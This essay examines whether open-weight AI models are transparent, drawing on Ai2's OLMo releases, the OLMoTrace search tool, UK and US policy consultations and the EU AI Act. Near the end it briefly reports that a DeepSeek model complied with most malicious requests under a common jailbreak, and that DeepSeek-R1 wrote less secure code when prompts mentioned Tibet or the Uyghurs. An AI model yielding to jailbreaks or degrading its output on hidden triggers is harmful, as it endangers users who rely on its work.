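James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), argues in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (4 August 2026) that people can download an open-weight model and keep their data on their own machines, but still can't see how the developer built it, what it learned from or why it behaves as it does. He calls this "open distribution" rather than an open model, and thinks that calling a model "open" suggests people can trust it. He agrees with the instinct behind the July letter in defence of open weights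 but argues that the letter doesn't go far enough.

Landay wants developers to also release their code and either the training data or a thorough, auditable account of the data, which would meet "Open Science", the highest standard in White and colleagues' framework. Otherwise, he argues, researchers can't study how the data shape a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly the data represent different groups of people. He thinks universities should build such models because they can plan beyond a product cycle and pursue questions that won't earn money. Landay runs a university institute that would presumably benefit, though that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

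He overstates the point when he says that researchers without the data can only observe a finished system from the outside and guess why it behaves as it does. People with the weights can also experiment on the inside of a model, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with Qwen's political censorship. But their method didn't show where the censorship came from, and the training data and code might have settled that.

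### What a full release adds

The best-known fully open language models are the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 is a non-profit, so it isn't in the transparency index, which covers only companies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that includes the "entire model flow", meaning the data, code and checkpoints from every stage of development. The larger of the two Olmo 3 sizes has 32 billion weights. On reasoning tests it came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size, although Ai2 had trained it on about a sixth as much text. Fully open models have so far been much smaller than Kimi K3, which has nearly 90 times as many weights as the larger Olmo 3.

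With these materials, outsiders can investigate questions that they could not answer from the final weights:

| Question | What outsiders need |
|---|---|
| Where might a behaviour have come from? | the training data |
| Had the model already seen a test question? | the training data |
| When did an ability appear? | intermediate checkpoints |
| Would the model behave differently if one part of its training changed? | the training data and code, and enough computing power to train again |

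The second question matters because a model trained on a test's questions may score well by reproducing memorized answers. Ettinger and colleagues describe how this can distort research on reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good answers. If the test questions were in the earlier training data, rewards unrelated to whether an answer is right can raise the model's score as much as rewards for correct answers. A researcher who doesn't know what was in that data could easily credit the new training method for the improvement.

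Ai2 removed material from a set of its reinforcement-learning problems that overlapped with the earlier training data, and published both the problems and the data so that others can check. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

For the third question, researchers give the same test to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different times. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), for example, uses 42 checkpoints of Olmo 3. The first 21 run from the untrained model to step 1,413,814, the end of the first training stage. Wiggers says in *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) that researchers have used checkpoints from Pythia, an older fully open series, to study how models memorise information and develop new abilities. The final version alone could not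 have shown that Nanda and colleagues' addition network memorised answers long before it learned to add.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

The training data for the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 26,000 years to read without a break. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a search tool that finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data. The search takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer.

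The tool can search so much text quickly because Ai2 has built a sorted index of it in advance. The index has an entry for every position in the training data, ordered by the text that follows that position, as a dictionary orders words. To look up part of an answer, the program finds where it would fall in the index. The longest matching passage must begin at the position listed in one of the two neighbouring entries. If the program halved the part of the index left to search at each step, it would need about 42 steps to find the right place among 4.6 trillion tokens.

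Most matches are uninteresting, because phrases such as "one of the most" appear everywhere. The program therefore estimates how likely each matching passage is to occur by chance:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is that token's share of the training data. Suppose one passage has five common tokens that each make up a fiftieth of the data, and another has three rare ones that each make up a hundred-thousandth. The first has a P of about 3 in a billion and the second 1 in a million billion, so the second is more distinctive even though it is shorter. The program keeps the passages with the lowest P, about 23 for an average answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation.

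Liu and colleagues give three examples. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found the same words in the training data, with links to web pages where a user could check the claim. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool traced "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. When OLMo solved a problem from a mathematics competition, the tool found that the data from the last stage of training contained one step of its calculation, that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten.

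The third example is the easiest to misread, because OLMo may have remembered that line or may have learned the formula from many textbooks and worked out the number. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents the tool finds as causes of an answer or as evidence that it is true. Other methods estimate how much each training document influenced an answer, but they need too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

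OLMoTrace also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and found that it did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but much worse on those longer than 15, because each changed name interrupts the match. A search for exact wording could miss a reworded test question for the same reason.

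Two groups have used Ai2's releases to look more directly for the causes of a model's behaviour. In September 2026 Ai2 reported that Goodfire had studied Ai2's preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples and tested fixes that kept the wider benefits of the training. Testing a fix gives stronger evidence of a cause than finding a matching passage, because it shows what happens when the training changes.

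In the other group, at Georgia Tech, doctoral student Glenn Matlin and a co-author wanted to know which texts had taught OLMo to reason about social situations. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, they found that writing with a lot of dialogue and personal interaction had an outsized influence. Ai2 has an interest in promoting research that uses its models, but neither group could have done this work with the weights alone.

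### What full openness leaves unexplained

Even a complete release doesn't guarantee that people can do what its supporters hope. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, distinguish the properties of a release, such as its files and licences, from what people can do with it and the effects of doing so. They argue that the properties don't always lead to the effects. For instance, a licence may let everyone modify a model, but most people may not be able to afford the computers they need. The paper's main example is an invented model for a minority dialect whose speakers don't know they are allowed to adapt it, so its claim rests on argument rather than measurement.

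Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 at about 2.75 million dollars, for 56 days on 1,024 processors. Anyone may repeat the training with some of the data removed to see whether a behaviour disappears, but few can pay for it. Partly for this reason, Ai2 also makes small models. Its Olmicro series, released in November 2026, has five, the smallest with 275 million weights.

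A full release shows how a developer built a model and what the model learned from, but it only partly answers Landay's last complaint, that people can't see why a model behaves as it does, and more money wouldn't change that. Matlin's result, for example, identifies the kind of writing that helped OLMo reason about people, but not the calculation OLMo performs when it works out that a character in a story is embarrassed.

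This gap can remain even when researchers know everything about how a small network was trained. Nanda and colleagues had written the code for their addition network and had every sum it learned from, but they still had to analyse the network itself to work out its method. No one could have predicted from the sums alone whether one of Zhong and colleagues' networks would learn the Clock or the Pizza method.

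Training data can still make that research easier by giving researchers clues about what to look for, as it did for the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game.

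## How have governments treated openness as a form of transparency?

Governments have discussed open models mainly as a matter of competition and national security. When British and American officials have linked openness to transparency, they have usually meant that outsiders can examine a published model, and they have still described models as poorly understood. The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model is highly transparent if its developer publishes the weights and some basic information, and it therefore exempts many such developers from some paperwork.

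### The House of Lords inquiry

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which received Andreessen Horowitz's evidence, also heard from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written submissions. On 8 November 2023 it questioned four of the witnesses about open and closed models, and they valued openness for quite different reasons (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

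Moez Draief, who ran Mozilla.ai, called open source "a means of creating transparency around the technology", because many people can examine a model, test it in different settings and fix problems. Draief was describing access to the models and did not suggest that anyone already understood them. Some companies' safety guardrails, Draief said, break soon after release "and we do not know why". When a peer asked how much a developer must publish to count as open, Draief declined to set a minimum and said that developers could let people examine some parts through an interface without publishing those parts.

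Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, said that disclosure is what really matters in openness, such as model cards that consumers and regulators can read. Solaiman also pointed out that a model can be open and still inaccessible to researchers who lack the computers to run it.

John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, doubted that publishing something too complex to understand would help much. He saw no point in reading two billion weights, because they "will not tell me anything". Kimi K3 has 1,400 times as many. He would rather know whether the training data resemble the cases a model will face, because a model built to recommend sepsis treatment for adults may give bad advice about children.

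McDermid also described investigating a failure of Britain's air traffic control system in 2014. The designers found the fault in the code within 45 minutes because they had built the system to be analysable. McDermid said AI needed the same kind of diagnosis, but that probably nobody knew how to do it.

Adriano Koshiyama, of the audit company Holistic AI, gave the best practical argument for openness. The company used the same process for open and closed systems, but open ones were generally much easier to audit because the auditors had everything they needed and didn't have to negotiate with a client's IT department. As an example of the limits of auditing, Koshiyama said academics had repeatedly found racial, gender and age bias in facial-recognition models published on the code-sharing site GitHub, yet nobody had fixed the models and people were still using them.

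The written evidence was similarly divided. OpenUK, which represents the country's open-technology businesses, predicted that language models would become more open, "creating transparency and trust", and repeated the "many eyes" argument from software. But it said that people would understand the training data only if the data also had a suitable open licence. It had worked with Meta on the release of Llama 2, but told the committee that Llama 2 was not open source.

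In *Oxford Internet Institute, University of Oxford—written evidence*, Bean, Kirk and colleagues challenged the comparison between open models and open-source software. They argued that open-source software has proved safe because anyone can inspect all of it, while most "open" models come with little information about their training data. They called Meta's vague description of Llama 2's training data irresponsible.

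They also counted 313,676 models on Hugging Face on 1 September 2023, of which 73 per cent had no downloads. The "many eyes" argument can't apply to a model that nobody has downloaded. It is more plausible for the 94 models with more than a million downloads each, although most people who download a model probably want to use it rather than look for flaws.

Bean and colleagues wanted developers to disclose documentation of their data, training and tests, but did not discuss whether complete documentation would explain what a model computes.

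### "Open access" and the committee's conclusions

Bean and colleagues suggested calling these models "open access" until people agreed on what "open source" meant for AI. The committee adopted the term in its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The term suits models with public weights because it describes what people get without implying that they also get readable source code.

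The committee wrote that people typically call a model's way of reaching an answer a "black box" because they can't always trace how a given input leads to an output, and that researchers were working on the problem. Later it called language models "very complex and poorly understood" and said their datasets were so large that "meaningful transparency is difficult". It made no exception for open models in either passage. The committee quoted Andreessen Horowitz on the danger of large companies capturing their regulators, but its account of the black box contradicts the firm's claim that the industry had solved the problem.

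The committee was more receptive to the idea that openness helps auditors. It reprinted a chart by Solaiman that labels fully closed models "low auditability" and fully open ones "high auditability". It also reported Solaiman's view that openness provides better transparency, but presented this as a witness's opinion.

The committee's recommendations on open models were mostly about matters other than transparency. It wanted the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy without favouring either open or closed models. It considered a ban on open models disproportionate and probably ineffective, but worried that dangerous ones could spread beyond anyone's control. It therefore asked the government's AI Safety Institute to find ways of tracking released models, to standardise the documentation people should expect with them, and to review how far it was safe to publish code,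 weights and training data. The request for standard documentation suggests that the committee did not consider published weights self-explanatory.

### The American consultation

The executive order that prompted Andreessen Horowitz's letter to President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its conclusions that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024).

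In one of the comments, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, listed "ensuring transparency" as one of three likely benefits of open models, along with distributing power and encouraging innovation. It wrote that open models "allow more in-depth study of the released components", a claim only about access to the parts that a developer releases. The group relied heavily on the record of open-source software but warned that this record "is not a promise" that open AI would have all the same benefits.

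OpenAI's comment to NTIA was about the developer's ability to see how people use its model. OpenAI said that having people use ChatGPT through its own interface had helped it disrupt hackers linked to foreign governments. A developer that publishes weights lets outsiders examine the model more closely, but it can no longer see what users do with it. NTIA noted that these hackers had chosen a closed model even though open ones were available.

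NTIA called weights, together with data and source code, a "critical piece of any accountability regime". It said, correctly, that access to weights alone was not enough for the more exhaustive kinds of testing. It also said that such access was "necessary for most useful testing of foundation models", which is probably too strong, because testers often find serious faults just by sending a model questions. Even if most useful testing does require weights, that supports giving them to auditors, and NTIA acknowledged that a developer could give them to vetted researchers without publishing them.

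NTIA also tried to count only "marginal" benefits and risks, meaning those that public weights add beyond what closed models and other technologies already bring. By that standard, some of the transparency people credit to open weights shouldn't count, because closed developers can also publish documentation and invite auditors. The marginal benefit of publishing weights is that outsiders can examine the model without the developer's permission and check one another's work.

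On interpretability, NTIA said only that open weights let more people research it. It came closest to claiming that openness makes models understandable when it wrote that an industry with many open-weight models makes it easier for people "to understand how models are developed and function". This is a reasonable description of what research on open models can contribute, but not of what the weights show by themselves.

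NTIA also recommended that the government encourage audits and disclosures for powerful models, and require them if appropriate, whether or not the models' weights are public. It therefore didn't treat publishing the weights as a substitute for audits or disclosures.

NTIA's most useful point about scrutiny was that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so evidence that a model is too dangerous to publish may arrive only after publication, when nobody can recall the weights. Public weights can help people learn what is wrong with a model, but informing the decision to publish requires giving someone access while the model is still closed. NTIA concluded that the evidence in 2024 neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future, and advised the government to keep monitoring the risks.

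### The AI Action Plan and Chinese models

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has separate items on open models and on interpretability. The administration supports open models because start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, and because businesses and government agencies can run them without sending sensitive data to another company. It also hopes that American open models will become a global standard.

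In the item on interpretability, the administration acknowledged that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are "poorly understood" and that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer. It proposed a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but did not suggest that publishing more models would solve the problem. The two items connect most closely in a remark that academics often need a model's weights and training data to do rigorous experiments. That seems the right way to relate them, because it treats access as something researchers need to look for an explanation.

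The plan also required the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. The weights of several leading Chinese models were already public, but officials still had to test the models for political slant. That September the centre published results for three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, one of them complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

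When the administration considered sanctions on some Chinese labs in July 2026, one accusation was that Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot AI published K3's weights that month, but they could not settle the matter because they don't show whether a person or another model wrote the training texts. An investigator could run both models and look for similarities, but K3 might also have picked up Claude's habits from text that people had posted online. Moonshot AI's training data and records would be much better evidence, but publishing the weights did not reveal them.

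### What the EU's AI Act presumes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, opens with recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law but do not create duties themselves. *Recital 102*, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, states that general-purpose models released under free and open-source licences should count as ensuring "high levels of transparency and openness" if the public has access to their parameters, including the weights, and to information on their architecture and how to use them.

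The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or the training code, and nobody has to be able to explain the model. The presumption is about access to the weights and a little disclosure.

Its legal effect is limited. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, these developers should get exceptions from "transparency-related requirements", unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning roughly that it is powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act's Articles 53 and 55 turn this into duties:

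| Duty of the developer | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | exempt | required |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | exempt | required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | required | required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | required | required |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | not required | required |

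Lawmakers presumed that open-source models are transparent, but they kept two duties for all of them because an open-source release "does not necessarily reveal substantial" information about the training data or about how the developer complied with copyright law, as *Recital 104* acknowledges.

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

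operations ≈ 6 × weights in use per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so training it on about 16 trillion tokens would cross the threshold. Developers of large models now often use more than that. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, and DeepSeek trained its underlying model on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The exemption is therefore more likely to help developers of small and medium-sized models than developers of the largest ones.

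In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how it would apply these rules. It interprets "open-source" strictly. A developer can't claim the exemption if the licence allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires companies above a certain size to get separate permission. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify because it has a revenue limit. The Commission also says that usage information should cover a model's capabilities and limitations. These conditions make it harder for companies to benefit from calling a model open when it isn't, but they concern only what people may do with a model and what the developer says about it.

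The Act has different rules for AI systems, which are products built on models. The law firm Orrick explains in *The EU AI Act* (2024) that the exception for open-source systems doesn't cover those that the Act bans or classes as high-risk, or some that interact directly with people. A hospital or employer therefore can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by using an open-source system.

### What an inspector can learn from source code

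The Act also lets authorities demand source code. Under Article 74, the national authorities that supervise high-risk systems can ask for it if they need it to judge whether a system complies with the law, but only after they have exhausted tests and checks using the developer's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

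Suppose an inspector is investigating an invented bank's system for deciding who gets a loan, which is a high-risk use under the Act. The system's source code might do the following:

1. Read the applicant's income, debts and postcode.
2. Pass them to a trained model, which returns p, the probability that the applicant won't repay.
3. Refuse the loan if p is above 0.10.
4. Send the application to a member of staff if p is between 0.08 and 0.10.
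5. Record the decision in a log.

The inspector can learn from the code which facts the system uses, where the cut-offs are, and that most refusals never reach a person. If a programmer had written a rule adding 0.03 to p for applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the inspector could find the line and tell the bank to remove it.

But if the trained model had learned to do the same thing from past lending decisions, the code would not show it. The inspector would need to run the model on an application, then change only the postcode and run it again. If p rose from 0.08 to 0.11, the postcode alone would have turned a referral to staff into a refusal. The inspector would have to repeat this with many applications, because the postcode might matter only for people with low incomes. Even then, the model might treat two groups differently because of their debts or incomes, and the inspector would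 have to decide whether that was unfair.

The lawmakers seem to have understood that code and weights differ. An independent certification body must approve some high-risk systems before they are sold, and Annex VII lets that body examine the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", as a last resort. Article 74 gives national authorities a right to source code but doesn't mention parameters, and the Act doesn't define source code. An inspector who received only the bank's program could therefore still lack the weights, which matter most.

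The Commission can download an open-weight model's weights like anyone else, but may need these powers to obtain what the developer has not published, such as the training code. From that code it could learn what the developer rewarded and how it filtered the data, but not what goals the model had learned, as the CoinRun experiment showed.

### Is the presumption defensible?

There is a good case for the presumption as a rule about paperwork. A company that builds a product on a closed model depends on the developer to explain what the model can do and how to connect to it. With an open model, the company has the files and can run its own tests. Many open developers are also universities, non-profits or small teams that earn nothing from a release, and some might stop publishing if they had to maintain a file for regulators. The Act withdraws the exemption from the most powerful models, which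 limits the harm if the presumption is wrong.

Even so, the exemption covers more than the presumption can justify. These developers don't have to keep technical documentation on how they trained the model, where the data came from, or how much computing power and energy they used. People can't recover most of this from the weights, and the required public summary provides only some of the missing information about the data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also found that several open developers disclose little on these subjects. Lawmakers could have exempted developers only from documenting what a release already shows, such as the model's size, architecture and input format.

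The presumption is wrong if it is taken to mean that people can know what an open model will do. The Act doesn't rely on it for the most powerful models, whose developers have to test them even if the weights are public. But it does apply to models with serious flaws. DeepSeek-R1 appears to meet the conditions in Recital 102 because it has an unrestricted licence, public weights, a published architecture and instructions for use. It would also have met them during the ten months between its release and CrowdStrike's report that it wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs.
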